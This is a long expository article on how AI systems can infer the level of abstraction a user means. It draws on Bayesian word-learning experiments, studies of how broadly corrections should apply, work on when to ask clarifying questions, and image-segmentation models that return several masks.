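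or 8 percent. The assumed 0.70 makes little difference, since 0.60 gives 9 percent and 0.80 gives 7 percent. The prior matters much more. If the user is a breeder whose earlier requests were nearly all about particular breeds, the system might start at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the result would be 44 percent. Even then, a bare "dog" is substantial evidence for the basic level.

This calculation is about identifying one object, which is a different task from asking for a class. In the game, a player who typed "dog" could see the greyhound and so had a reason to be more specific. A user who asks for "pictures of dogs" may be thinking only of Dalmatians and may not notice that the word covers more. If users who wanted Dalmatians said "dogs" 30 percent of the time, the result with equal priors would be 30 percent instead of 8. The game did not measure how often this happens. Its targets were all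 whole objects, so it also did not measure how often people say "dog" when they mean the ear.

The modifiers are useful evidence in either task. When players needed a narrower level but used the basic-level noun, they added a modifier in nearly four out of five cases. A system that uses only the noun would treat "spotted dog" as "dog" and miss the clearest sign that the user wanted something narrower.

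### What examples add

A user can also show what they want with examples. Suppose someone selects three photographs of Dalmatians in a picture library and asks for "more like these". Most people would suspect that the user wants Dalmatians, because if the user had wanted dogs in general, it would be a strange coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians. A system that only rules out readings would learn nothing from the second and third photographs, since every reading that fits the first also fits the other two.

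Xu and Tenenbaum turn this into a formula. They assume that the examples are a random sample from the class the person has in mind. If that class has K members, the probability of picking any particular one is 1/K. If each choice is independent and repeats can occur, the probability of a particular series of *n* examples is

P(examples | class) = (1 / size of class)ⁿ

provided that every example belongs to the class. If one does not, the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours the smallest class that contains all the examples, and the preference grows exponentially with the number of examples.

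Suppose the library contains 5 Dalmatians, 20 dogs including the Dalmatians, and 200 animals including the dogs. The system has a strong prior for the everyday level, with 0.1 for "Dalmatians", 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.1 for "animals". After one photograph of a Dalmatian, it multiplies each prior by one over the size of the class:

- Dalmatians: 0.1 / 5 = 0.02
- Dogs: 0.8 / 20 = 0.04
- Animals: 0.1 / 200 = 0.0005

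These add up to 0.0605, so "dogs" has a probability of 0.04 / 0.0605, or 66 percent. After three Dalmatians, the system divides by the cube of each size. This gives 0.0008 for "Dalmatians", 0.0001 for "dogs" and almost nothing for "animals", so "Dalmatians" now has a probability of 89 percent.

| Examples | "Dalmatians" | "Dogs" | "Animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| Two Dalmatians | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |
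| Three Dalmatians | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| A Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier | 0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With these numbers, a second Dalmatian is enough to overturn an eight-to-one preference for the everyday level. The last row shows that examples can also make the everyday level more certain.

The system can judge a new photograph by adding up the probabilities of all the classes that would include it, without first settling on one class. After one example of a Dalmatian, a poodle has a 67 percent chance of being something the user wants, and a cat has a 1 percent chance. After three Dalmatians, the poodle's chance falls to 11 percent.

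### How people generalise from examples

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise in this way. Using photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, they showed 22 adults one or three examples of an invented word, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures.

After one example, such as a Dalmatian, people chose 96 percent of the pictures from the same subordinate category, 76 percent of the others from the same basic category and 9 percent of the others from the same superordinate category. After three matching examples, such as three Dalmatians, these figures were 95, 16 and 1 percent. After three different kinds of dog, or the equivalent for vegetables and vehicles, people chose 91 percent of the pictures at the basic level and 4 percent at the superordinate level.

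Xu and Tenenbaum then compared the choices with their model. They estimated the size of each class from how similar people thought its members were. The prior favoured classes that are distinct from those around them. Without this prior, the size principle would favour odd classes such as "dogs with a lot of white fur", which is smaller than "dogs" but much less distinct.

This version matched the adults' choices with a correlation of 0.89, but it predicted too few basic-level choices after a single example. When Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors of the basic-level classes by 10, the correlation rose to 0.99. The improvement is less impressive because they chose the factor of 10 to fit the data. Still, it suggests that adults combine a preference for the basic level with evidence from the examples, and that neither alone is enough to explain their choices.

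Children showed a weaker preference for the basic level. In an experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, a single example led them to accept 40 percent of the other objects in its basic category, compared with 76 percent for the adults. After three matching examples, they accepted only 6 percent. Adding the extra basic-level preference did not improve the model for children. Its correlation was 0.91 without the preference and 0.89 with it. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may acquire the preference through long experience with how people use words. If so, a system could also learn its prior from usage, and could learn a different one for birdwatchers or web developers.

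In the experiment with children, the researchers named the same object three times in the single-example condition, so both groups heard the word equally often. Only the children who saw three different objects narrowed their choices. By the same reasoning, a user who refers to one photograph three times has given only one example.

### Examples seen together or one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that people narrow their choices because they can compare the examples side by side, and that they may not be reasoning about coincidences. People who see three green peppers in a row can easily notice a small feature the peppers share. People who see them separately may remember only a general impression.

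They repeated the task with adults and varied how the examples appeared. The figures show how many of the other pictures from the same basic category people chose.

| How the matching examples appeared | After one example | After several |
|---|---|---|
| Three together | 48% | 11% |
| Three, one after another | 31% | 53% |
| Six, one after another | 40% | 52% |

When the examples appeared one after another, seeing three made people generalise more broadly, the reverse of the original result. The size principle implies that six examples should narrow the choice even further than three, but the difference in the last row could be due to chance. The reversal is a serious objection for an assistant, since users often give examples at different points in a conversation.

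But the experiments also differed in the order of their trials. Spencer and colleagues put the trials with several examples first, to prevent other trials from influencing the sequential ones. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study saw the single examples first. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) varied the order and the timing separately, along with two smaller details, in 12 experiments with 50 participants each.

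They reproduced both results. When the single-example trials came first, people narrowed their choices strongly after three examples, whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, with an effect of between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared for examples shown together and tended to reverse for examples shown in sequence. Across all the studies, the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect, but timing on its own did not.

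Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three green peppers treat a single green pepper as the fourth, so they generalise narrowly from it too, leaving no difference between one example and three. But the order mattered just as much when the single pepper had a different invented name, which weakens this account. Lewis and Frank also have only a speculative explanation for why the effect reversed with sequential examples. *Learning words in space and time* continues the dispute by offering a rival to the Bayesian model, a formal model based on the step-by-step processes behind people's choices.

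The larger set of experiments makes it likely that people can infer the intended level from examples they see one at a time. It also suggests that examples from earlier in a conversation are still evidence of the level a user intends. An assistant that treats each message separately would miss that evidence.

Another limitation is that these experiments measured how people interpret someone else's examples, whereas an assistant needs to know how users choose their own. A user may pick the first three photographs that come up, all taken on the same afternoon. If the assistant had shown the user only Dalmatians, every reading would predict that the user would choose three Dalmatians, so the choice would not change the priors. Spencer and colleagues cite another study by Xu and Tenenbaum in which people generalised more broadly from examples they had picked themselves than from those picked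 by a knowledgeable teacher. The size principle is therefore safest when the user had a varied set to choose from and picked the examples to show what they wanted.

### How far a correction extends

A correction can also be ambiguous about its level. If a user reads a draft email and says "make this shorter", the instruction could apply to that draft, to all the user's emails or to every future reply. The user will have to repeat the instruction if the assistant interprets it too narrowly, but an assistant that interprets it too broadly will give a two-line answer the next time the user wants a detailed explanation.

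An even broader reading applies the correction to other people too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes instructions for an AI evaluator to decide whether one user's feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Corrections of factual errors qualify, but "Make it shorter" is given as an example that does not, because it is subjective and applying it might make the answer worse for others. The researchers chose this rule, but it reflects a sensible prior, since people differ more in how much detail they want than in whether they want the facts to be right.

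Repeated corrections, like repeated examples, can show how broadly a user means a request. Suppose an assistant has written 200 replies for a user, 20 of them emails, and the user has asked for a shorter version three times, always for an email. If the user wanted all replies to be shorter and was equally likely to object to any of them, the probability that all three corrections would concern emails is (20/200)³, or 1 in 1,000. The corrections are therefore strong evidence that the user wants shorter emails rather than shorter replies in general. Corrections to an email, a summary and a piece of code would favour the broader reading. This inference depends on how the corrections arose. A user who reads only the emails closely would complain only about emails, even if they wanted every reply to be shorter.

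*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of models applying corrections too broadly. It gave a small language model 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It measured how much better the model followed each piece where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, which ideally would be 0.

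| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO, the study's training method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted changes but also made it ignore much of the feedback it should have followed. C3PO balanced the two better. For each piece of feedback, another model wrote some requests the feedback applied to and some similar requests it didn't. If the feedback was to answer Python coding questions with code alone, one of the similar requests was a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The small model then learned to prefer revised answers where the feedback applied and to keep its original answers for the similar requests and for unrelated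 ones.

The model is far behind current ones, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The task was also easier in one respect than interpreting "make this shorter", which doesn't state where it applies. The feedback about the boss does, so the model only has to respect that limit.

More recent work has found errors in both directions. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents carry a correction over to later tasks. It used real corrections from about two months of one user's work and tested six models on 19 tasks where the same preferences applied. The agents followed 31.6 percent of the preferences with no record of the corrections, and 42.5 percent with Mem0, a memory system that stores past exchanges and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. They followed 55 percent when all the preferences were written out as rules, and selecting only the relevant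 rules made no real difference.

The figure rose to 70.1 percent when each rule specified where it applied and what would break it, and a checker tested the agent's work against the rule. Because this condition added both explicit scope and checking, the comparison doesn't show how much the scope alone contributed. Agents often repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it, so checking probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

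The TellOnce system learns such rules from conversation. When a user corrects the agent, the system determines whether the correction should last and whether it applies everywhere or only in, say, one project. It does not store instructions meant only for the current task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the rule's scope remains unclear. The user's latest instruction always overrides a stored rule.

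In tests with simulated users, compared with the best rival system, TellOnce reduced the share of responses that broke a preference from 73.6 to 34.7 percent for one model. But this measure counts only preferences that applied to the task, so it would not directly show whether the system followed rules where it shouldn't have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous corrections may be hard to interpret reliably.

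*OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether conversational systems with long-term memory apply user preferences where they don't belong. The systems retrieved stored information about the user even when it was completely irrelevant, and the models attended more to it than to the user's question. *PairPref* (2026) reports a related failure in which models often selected the appropriate reply when they had to choose, but applied the stored preference in both of the answers they wrote themselves. A system may therefore infer the right scope and still not act on it, so better inference would solve only part of the problem.

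One remedy is to settle a correction's scope when it arrives. The memory system in *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those that should last. It does not keep the first kind as new memories, and stores the second kind with the conditions under which they apply. But a single "make this shorter" gives little basis for choosing among these. If a system keeps several readings open, later corrections could show which one is right, as the third Dalmatian does in the picture library.

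Any such system still needs realistic priors for how broadly people mean their corrections to apply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a step toward this by asking users to judge replies that draw on memory in different ways, then learning from those judgments when and how memory should shape an answer. The judgments are only indirect evidence of scope, because someone who dislikes a short reply today may have meant an earlier request for brevity to apply to everything and since changed their mind.

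## The case for asking the user

The user usually knows what they meant, while inference gives only a probability. In the earlier example, a coding agent estimated an 84 percent chance that "remove the header" meant one page. If 100 users typed those words in the same situation, about 16 would want something else, and the agent would have no evidence left to tell which ones. It could find out by asking, "Only on this page, or on every page?"

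A silent guess also hides an assumption. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the header, and the agent removes it only from the open page and replies "Done". A user who wanted it gone from every page has no reason to check the others. Wrong guesses are easier to catch in answers than in edits. Someone who wanted the breed and is told "a dog" can say so immediately, but a user may not notice for weeks that an edit missed some files or changed too many.

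This second argument supports being open about assumptions, which the agent can also do after acting. It could remove the header and then write, "I removed it from this page only." The user could then correct the assumption, although the first attempt would still be wrong. The reason to ask beforehand is that the user has information the agent can't get any other way.

### What librarians learned

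Librarians have long faced this problem, and they use a conversation called the reference interview to work out what a visitor needs. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor drew on long interviews with specialist librarians to describe how a need changes before anyone hears it. It begins as a vague sense that something is missing, becomes a rambling description in the person's head, and then becomes a clear question, which the person rewords to suit what they think the library can deliver. The librarian hears only this last version, which Taylor calls the compromised need, and has to work back from it. In one of Taylor's examples, the subject is narrowed from biomedicine to genetics to the genetic code in DNA.

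Nordlie (1999), in *User revealment*, recorded 170 conversations at a Norwegian public library and analysed 50 of the half that were about a topic. In at least 60 percent of the 50, the opening request was less specific than what the visitor needed. One man asked for a book on dragon ships and stave churches, but wanted pictures of the carved figure at the front of a ship, for a dragon boat festival. A woman who was preparing for a relative's hundredth birthday asked for material on the year 1895, and left with copies of the local newspaper from that year.

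Nordlie chose these 50 conversations because they involved some back-and-forth, so the figure is too high for requests in general. But even if the other 35 requests about a topic were all clear, the share would still be about 35 percent.

People did the same without a librarian. In 137 topic searches of the catalogue at Oslo's public library, the first search term matched the specificity of the user's interest only about a quarter of the time. About 45 percent of these searches failed, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the conversations with librarians. The comparison is rough because the users and libraries were different, and Nordlie counted a conversation as successful if the visitor left with something and seemed satisfied. Still, visitors often needed very little prompting to explain what they wanted, which suggests that most of them had a level in mind but hadn't stated it.

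Taylor's librarians also saw the opposite, with some visitors asking for something very specific, as if ashamed to show how little they knew. One asked for the magazine *Aviation Week* but needed material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. A system designed around Nordlie's figures to interpret every request more narrowly would fail this person. The stated level can be wrong in either direction, so the librarians' experience supports asking more than it supports a new default.

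### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divide the process into three steps:

1. The system decides whether to ask or to answer directly.
2. If it asks, it puts a clarifying question to the user and receives a reply.
3. It uses the reply to answer the original request.

If someone asks "Who won the US Open?", a system that answers directly might say Novak Djokovic. If it first asks "Which event?" and the user replies "Women's singles", it can answer Coco Gauff.

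Zhang and Choi focus on the first step. Asking the user helps only when the system is unsure what the user means, not when it doesn't know the answer. Many ambiguous requests also have one obvious reading. For example, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does.

Their method, INTENT-SIM, estimates how unsure the system is about what the user means. The model writes the question it would ask, and then writes ten replies that a user might give. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that intention. INTENT-SIM then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread:

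H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose the agent simulates replies to "Which header do you mean?" and finds three levels among them. The result can then be as high as 1.58 bits. It would be 0 if all the replies agreed.

| The whole block on this page | The headers on every page | One line of text | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 replies | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.49 |

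The sum for the last row is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, with rounding. An agent that can ask about only some of its requests would ask about those with the highest entropy.

The grouping step could go wrong when one reading is a more specific version of another. As Zhang and Choi describe it, two replies count as the same if either implies the other. This works for "the film" and "the television series", since neither implies the other. But "pictures of Dalmatians" implies "pictures of dogs", so the method could put both in one group and give an entropy of 0 even though the intended level is still unclear. A version for choosing between levels of abstraction should merge two replies only if each implies the other.

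### How much the questions helped

Zhang and Choi tested the first step on its own by having another model write the questions and the users' replies. This model had access to all the possible readings, so the results assume good questions and users who know what they mean.

On ambiguous factual questions, asking every time raised GPT-3's share of correct answers from 51.8 to 61.8 percent when each reading was weighted by how common it is. When all readings counted equally, the share rose more, from 22.7 to 40.8 percent. Asking therefore helped most with less common intentions, which a default is bound to miss.

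The researchers then limited how often the system could ask. The table shows how much of the gain from asking every time remained when INTENT-SIM chose which requests to ask about. The models answered factual questions, translated sentences, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task and model | Asking about 10% of requests | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from choosing at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
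| Factual questions, GPT-3 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 13B | 11% | 17% | 37% |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 7B | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Judging sentences, Llama 2 13B | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Judging sentences, Llama 2 7B | 24% | 24% | 15% |

In the best case, asking about fewer than a third of the requests kept nearly half of the gain. INTENT-SIM beat random choice in 12 of the 18 comparisons, often narrowly. Zhang and Choi also report the probability that it ranks a request that a question would help above one that it wouldn't, which ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.63. With GPT-3 on factual questions, a simpler method based on how much the model's direct answers vary kept the same share of the gain.

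These models are very old, but newer ones have not made the method reliable. *What Is a Clarification?* tested several ways of detecting whether a model knows more than one valid answer to a question, using models up to GPT-5.5. Most of the earlier methods, a group that included INTENT-SIM, came close to random guessing. The case for asking a well-chosen question is therefore stronger than the case for any particular way of deciding when to ask. Zhang and Choi's data also consisted mostly of words with several senses and questions with several separate answers, so they show little about levels of abstraction.

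### What makes an option valid

A question such as "Do you mean this page or every page?" needs good options to be useful. *What Is a Clarification?* sets out three conditions that can test those options. In the paper, a "clarification" is a reworded request that removes the ambiguity, not the question a system asks the user, so each option first has to be written as a complete request, such as "Remove the header from this page."

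- Uniqueness: the reworded request has exactly one right answer.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a valid answer to the original request.
- Answer equivalence: two rewordings count as the same if they lead to the same answer.

Both options about the header are faithful, since the user could have meant either. "Remove the footer from this page" would not be.

The options in a clarifying question can themselves be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks to have a header removed, and the assistant asks whether to remove it from this page or from every page. The answer settles how many pages to change, but not whether to remove one line of text or the whole block from each. "Do you mean the whole header block on this page, or on every page?" comes closer, but it leaves out the user who wanted only the line of text removed. Questions about a photograph can have the same problem. If the assistant asks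 "Do you mean the ear or the animal?" and the user replies "the animal", the assistant could still answer either "a dog" or "a Dalmatian".

Whether two options lead to the same edit depends on the project. If the site has only one page, "Remove it from this page" and "Remove it from every page" have the same result, so the question is pointless. If every page takes its header from one shared template, "Remove it from every page" and "Remove it from the template" are also equivalent, and offering both would only confuse the user.

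The paper's method, CircleClar, tests options in a similar way. It has a model list all the plausible answers to a request, reword the request to fit each answer, and answer each reworded version several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. CircleClar was the best method for recovering the set of valid answers a model has learned in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and data. A coding agent could adapt the idea by drafting the edit for each option more than once. If the drafts for one option differ, that option is still ambiguous, and if two options produce identical edits, the agent can drop one.

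### Three ways to put the question

An open question, such as "What exactly would you like me to remove?", lists no levels of abstraction, so it cannot omit the one the user intends. However, users may not realise which detail is missing, and someone who typed "remove the header" could reasonably reply "the header".

A question that names the levels avoids this by showing the user the options. A yes/no check of the most likely level is even shorter, but it may not identify the level the user wants. With the simulated replies split 5, 3 and 2, "Just the header block on this page?" gets a "yes" half the time. A "no" leaves the other two levels, at 60 and 40 percent. The check provides 1 bit of information on average, while a question naming all three levels provides the full 1.49 bits. With a split of 9, 1 and 0, the check is enough, because a "no" leaves only one possibility.

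A careless yes/no question can also mislead the agent when the levels are nested. If the agent asks "Should I remove the header from this page?", a user who wants it gone from every page can truthfully say yes, because this page is one of them. Someone looking for Dalmatians can also say yes to "Do you want pictures of dogs?" The question has to exclude the other levels, with wording such as "only" or "any breed".

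Guides to the reference interview commonly recommend that librarians ask open questions, especially about why the visitor needs something. In Nordlie's recordings, 85 percent of the librarians' questions were closed, meaning visitors could answer them with yes or no, and whether librarians asked open or closed questions had no visible effect on the outcome. But the librarians chose their own questions, and may have used open ones in the harder cases.

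Only 6 percent of the librarians' questions concerned the visitor's purpose. Visitors often volunteered it, and most changes in the direction of a search came from knowing it. Asking users what they are trying to achieve may therefore reveal the level of abstraction they intend, even if they would struggle to name it. For example, a user who asks for a new header because the logo looks dated probably wants it changed on every page.

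Tang and colleagues compared two ways of replying in simulated searches, with a language model playing the user. The user either had to pick the closest of five reworded queries or could answer a question from the system freely. The scores below are for one exchange with the study's best prompting method. A higher score means the pages the user wanted appear nearer the top of the results.

| Search collection | No question | Choice of five rewordings | Free reply |
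|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches, 2009–2012 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.244 |
| Web searches, 2013–2014 | 0.277 | 0.347 | 0.397 |
| Harder searches | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.125 |

Free replies did best in all three collections. On the harder searches, the forced choice was worse than not asking, perhaps because users had to pick one of five rewordings when none was right. Real users may benefit less from free replies, since the simulated users had a full description of what they wanted and always cooperated. Even so, the results support asking a question that names the likely levels and accepts any answer, such as "This page, every page, or something else?"

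### Training a model to ask

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions unprompted, so researchers have tried to train them to. This is hard partly because training often scores each reply on its own, and a clarifying question looks unhelpful by that measure because it contains no answer.

One remedy is to judge a reply by what happens later in the conversation. *What Is a Clarification?* describes work by Zhang, Knox and Choi that uses simulated future turns to teach a model whether to ask or answer. It also mentions ACT, a method for learning when to ask over several turns.

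To see why later turns matter, suppose 100 users point at the Dalmatian's ear and ask "What is this?" Fifty want the name of the part, 30 want the breed and 20 want the everyday name of the animal. Answering "an ear" satisfies 50. Asking first might satisfy 95, allowing for a few misunderstandings. If training rewards user satisfaction at the end of the conversation, asking scores 95 and answering directly scores 50. If 97 of the users had wanted the part, answering directly would score higher, 97 to 95. The same reward can therefore teach a model when to ask.

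Another approach is preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In their test, a conversation mentions a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks "Why can it fly?" The ideal reply names every possible referent and nothing else, as in "Do you mean the helicopter or the owl?"

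The training set had 1,388 pairs of replies in five languages, all about flying. Each pair contained a wrong reply from Llama and an ideal reply from another model. After training, Llama handled ambiguous questions substantially better, and the improvement extended to words with several meanings. Ellinger and Groh also tested cases with only one possible referent, such as a helicopter and a drum. Before training, Llama gave the ideal reply in 80.4 percent of these cases. Training has to preserve this ability, because learning to ask about the drum as well would make the model worse.

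The ideal reply could be either a question or an answer covering both the helicopter and the owl, so the training taught the model to recognise the alternatives more than to ask. Recognising levels of abstraction may well be harder, because the helicopter and the owl both appear in the conversation, whereas a user who says "the header" mentions neither the line of text nor the other pages.

### When the options or the user fall short

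A system's question is most likely to leave out the level the user wants when the system most needs help. An agent that has not seen the headers on other pages will not list them as an option, and its simulated users will not mention them either, so the entropy will be low and the agent may not ask. CircleClar has the same weakness, because it can only check answers that the model has already generated.

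Broader levels are especially easy to miss. When Tang and colleagues had a model label queries before writing questions, it applied the label "generalize" to fewer than 2 percent of short web searches and 12.3 percent of longer posts from question-and-answer sites. The visitor who asked for *Aviation Week* needed a broader option. An agent can reduce the problem by looking through the project before it asks and by considering at least one level above the user's wording as well as those below it. Letting the user answer in their own words also helps, although a user who sees a list of options may assume it is complete.

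The other objection is that the user may not know the answer, because some people are passing on a request from someone else. In Nordlie's recordings, visitors asking on someone else's behalf described the problem more fully at the start, but they were the only ones who could not clarify it further. An employee whose manager said "get rid of the header" may be in the same position, and a question will then only produce a guess or a delay.

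Other users have not decided what they want, and may not be able to until they see a result. Visitors in Nordlie's study changed their requests on their own initiative as often as in response to a question, sometimes because of material the librarian had shown them. The librarian who asked the fewest questions had the longest conversations, and those visitors ended up with needs at least as detailed as anyone else's. This weakens the case for questions specifically, since showing interest and showing material seem to have done much to help visitors develop their requests.

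Taylor describes a practice that suits these users. The librarian pauses the interview, makes a quick search and comes back with something to look at, asking "Is this what you mean?" A coding agent could do the same by showing a preview of one page without its header before changing any files. The user might then notice that the menu has disappeared along with the logo, and realise they only wanted to remove a line of text.

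## The case for giving several readings at once

A user who struggles to describe the level they want may recognise it as soon as they see it. Asking an image editor for "the sleeve with its cuff, but not the rest of the shirt" takes some thought and the right words, while picking the right outline from three takes one click. An answer that gives several readings, with a labelled result for each likely level, lets the user choose a level instead of describing it.

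The policy also suits people who have not settled on a level, like the library visitors who changed their requests after seeing some material. Unlike a clarifying question, it gives users something even if they never reply. If someone asks "What is this?" and the response says that the part is an ear and the animal is a Dalmatian, they have an answer whether they meant the part or the animal.

### Three outlines from one click

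The problem is explicit in image segmentation, the task of marking exactly which pixels belong to a thing. The marked area is called a mask. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presents SAM, a model designed to handle clicks that could mean either a shirt or the person wearing it. Newer versions have replaced SAM, but its treatment of ambiguity is simple.

The researchers required the model to return a reasonable mask for at least one of the things a click could mean. A model with a single output finds this hard. Suppose that half the training examples with a click on a shirt label the shirt, and the other half label the whole person. The model gives each pixel a value *p* between 0 (outside the mask) and 1 (inside it). For a pixel on the person's leg, the right value is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the rest. If training penalises the squared error, the average penalty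 is

0.5 × p² + 0.5 × (1 − p)²

This is smallest when *p* is 0.5, so the model learns to half-select the leg, which is wrong under both readings. SAM's loss functions, which measure how far a mask is from the label, are more complicated, but Mintun and colleagues report that a single-output model averages the valid masks in the same way.

SAM therefore draws three masks for a single click. The researchers chose three because nested masks are often at most three deep, with a whole, a part and a subpart, such as a person, a shirt and a sleeve. Training works as follows:

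1. The model draws three masks.
2. The training program compares each mask with the labelled one and calculates its loss.
3. It corrects the model only for the mask with the smallest loss.
4. A separate component learns to predict how closely each mask will match the label, and SAM uses these predictions to rank the masks.

Suppose the label is the shirt, and the three masks have losses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. Training improves only the second mask, because it has the lowest loss. If the next example labels the whole person and the first mask is closest, training improves only the first. Over many examples, the outputs can specialise in different levels, although nobody tells the model which labels are wholes and which are parts. If training corrected all three masks every time, they would move towards the same average.

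A second click usually makes the user's meaning clear, so SAM then returns a single mask from a fourth output reserved for this case. The extra masks also take little computation, because SAM does the heavy processing once per image and can then respond to each click in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

### What the extra masks were worth

Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on 23 collections of images, ranging from paintings to X-rays of luggage, giving it one click at the centre of each target. They scored each mask by dividing the area it shared with the labelled mask by the total area the two covered. SAM's top-ranked mask scored higher than the mask from RITM, a strong earlier program that draws only one, on 16 of the 23 collections. The best of SAM's three masks scored higher than RITM's on all 23.

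The second result is an oracle score, for which the researchers compared all three masks with the right answer and picked the best. It is the score users could get if they always chose correctly. On the seven collections where SAM's top-ranked mask scored worse than RITM's, SAM had often produced a better mask but ranked it lower.

A good outline can have a low overlap with the label. If a shirt covers 300 of the 1,000 pixels that make up a person, a perfect outline of the shirt scores only 0.3 when the label is the person. The researchers therefore also had people rate masks from 1 to 10, based on whether each mask covered a real object, had a clean boundary and fitted the click. The raters scored 1,000 masks per model from each of seven collections.

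SAM's average ratings were between 7 and 9, roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than those of a single-output version on all seven collections. The single-output version still beat RITM, so most of SAM's lead over RITM came from other improvements.

The study suggests that a model trained to keep the readings separate produces a better mask even when it shows only one. The study did not test whether people like choosing among three masks, because the raters saw one at a time.

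The extra masks helped more in another test, where nobody had to choose among them. The models proposed up to 1,000 masks per image, and the score depended on how many of the labelled objects those masks covered. SAM scored 59.3. The single-output version scored 54.9, although the researchers gave it four times as many clicks. For large objects, the scores were 86.9 and 74.4.

### What SAM 3 kept

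*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also handles video and short phrases such as "striped cat". It still draws three masks for every object it tracks, but it outputs only the most confident one. Video adds a complication, because a user may click on a bicycle tyre before the rest of the bicycle comes into view, and the click could have meant either the tyre or the whole bicycle.

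For phrases, the researchers moved further away from showing alternatives. Without special handling, SAM 3 tended to output several valid but conflicting readings of a phrase. Carion and colleagues thought this was bad for users because the masks contradicted each other and sometimes overlapped. They added two alternative scorers, each of which rates how well the masks fit the phrase, and trained only the one with the smaller loss on each example. Another component predicts which scorer is more likely to be right. This reduced the number of overlapping objects by 15 percent. SAM 3 therefore learns more than one reading but outputs only one, although its test data allows for several, with labels from three annotators for each phrase.

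SAM 3 lets the user choose between selecting one object and selecting every object of its class. A click on a dog selects that dog, while a box drawn around it as an example selects every dog in the picture. The example has to match the level of any phrase the user has typed. If someone types "fish" and then marks only a tail as an example, the model's behaviour is undefined, and the user has to change the phrase instead.

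A single click is still ambiguous, even with better models. On a test with 37 sets of images, SAM 3 averaged 66.1 percent overlap after one click, about the same as its predecessor, SAM 2.1, at 66.4 percent. After three clicks, SAM 3 reached 81.3 percent. Part of that gain probably comes from the extra clicks showing which level the user wants, though they also correct badly drawn edges.

### Setting the level or picking it automatically

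A fixed set of three masks may leave out the one the user wants, and at least two of the three are usually unnecessary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) make both objections in *GraCo* and let the user set the level of detail. The user clicks and gives a number from 0 (the finest detail) to 1 (the whole object).

To train the model, the researchers needed a number for every part. They used the average of two measures:

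granularity = 0.5 × (area of part / area of object) + 0.5 × semantic measure

The semantic measure compares how much an existing model's confidence varies within the part with how much it varies within the whole object. Area alone would be misleading, because a head takes up more of a cat than of a crane. If a part covers 20 percent of an object and has a semantic measure of 0.4, its granularity is 0.3.

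The table shows the average number of clicks each program needed to reach 85 percent overlap. Fewer clicks are better, and the programs are similar in size.

| Targets | SimpleClick, which draws one mask | SAM, best of its masks | GraCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objects (SBD) | 3.28 | 6.53 | 3.44 |
| Parts (PascalPart) | 10.97 | 13.68 | 6.38 |
| Parts (PartImageNet) | 8.58 | 12.98 | 6.01 |

GraCo needed far fewer clicks than SimpleClick for parts and almost as few for whole objects. But the researchers tried eleven settings for each target and counted the best, so the figures are for a user who always sets the level perfectly. On images from SAM's own training data, SAM's best mask had an average overlap of 0.88 after one click, compared with 0.78 for its top-ranked mask and 0.61 for GraCo. The difference between SAM's two scores is an estimate of what a user could gain by choosing from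 its list of masks instead of accepting the top-ranked one.

Few people would know which number to enter. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the best setting was about 0.1 for a cow's eye and about 0.6 for its head. A slider would be easier, since the user could watch the outline grow and stop when it looked right, again recognising the level instead of specifying it.

When a user clicks on a skirt, *PiClick* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws many candidate masks, including one of the skirt and one of the person wearing it. Earlier programs with several outputs often drew nearly identical masks. PiClick keeps its candidates different by sharing information between them while it draws them. It then estimates how well each candidate matches the user's target and suggests the best one.

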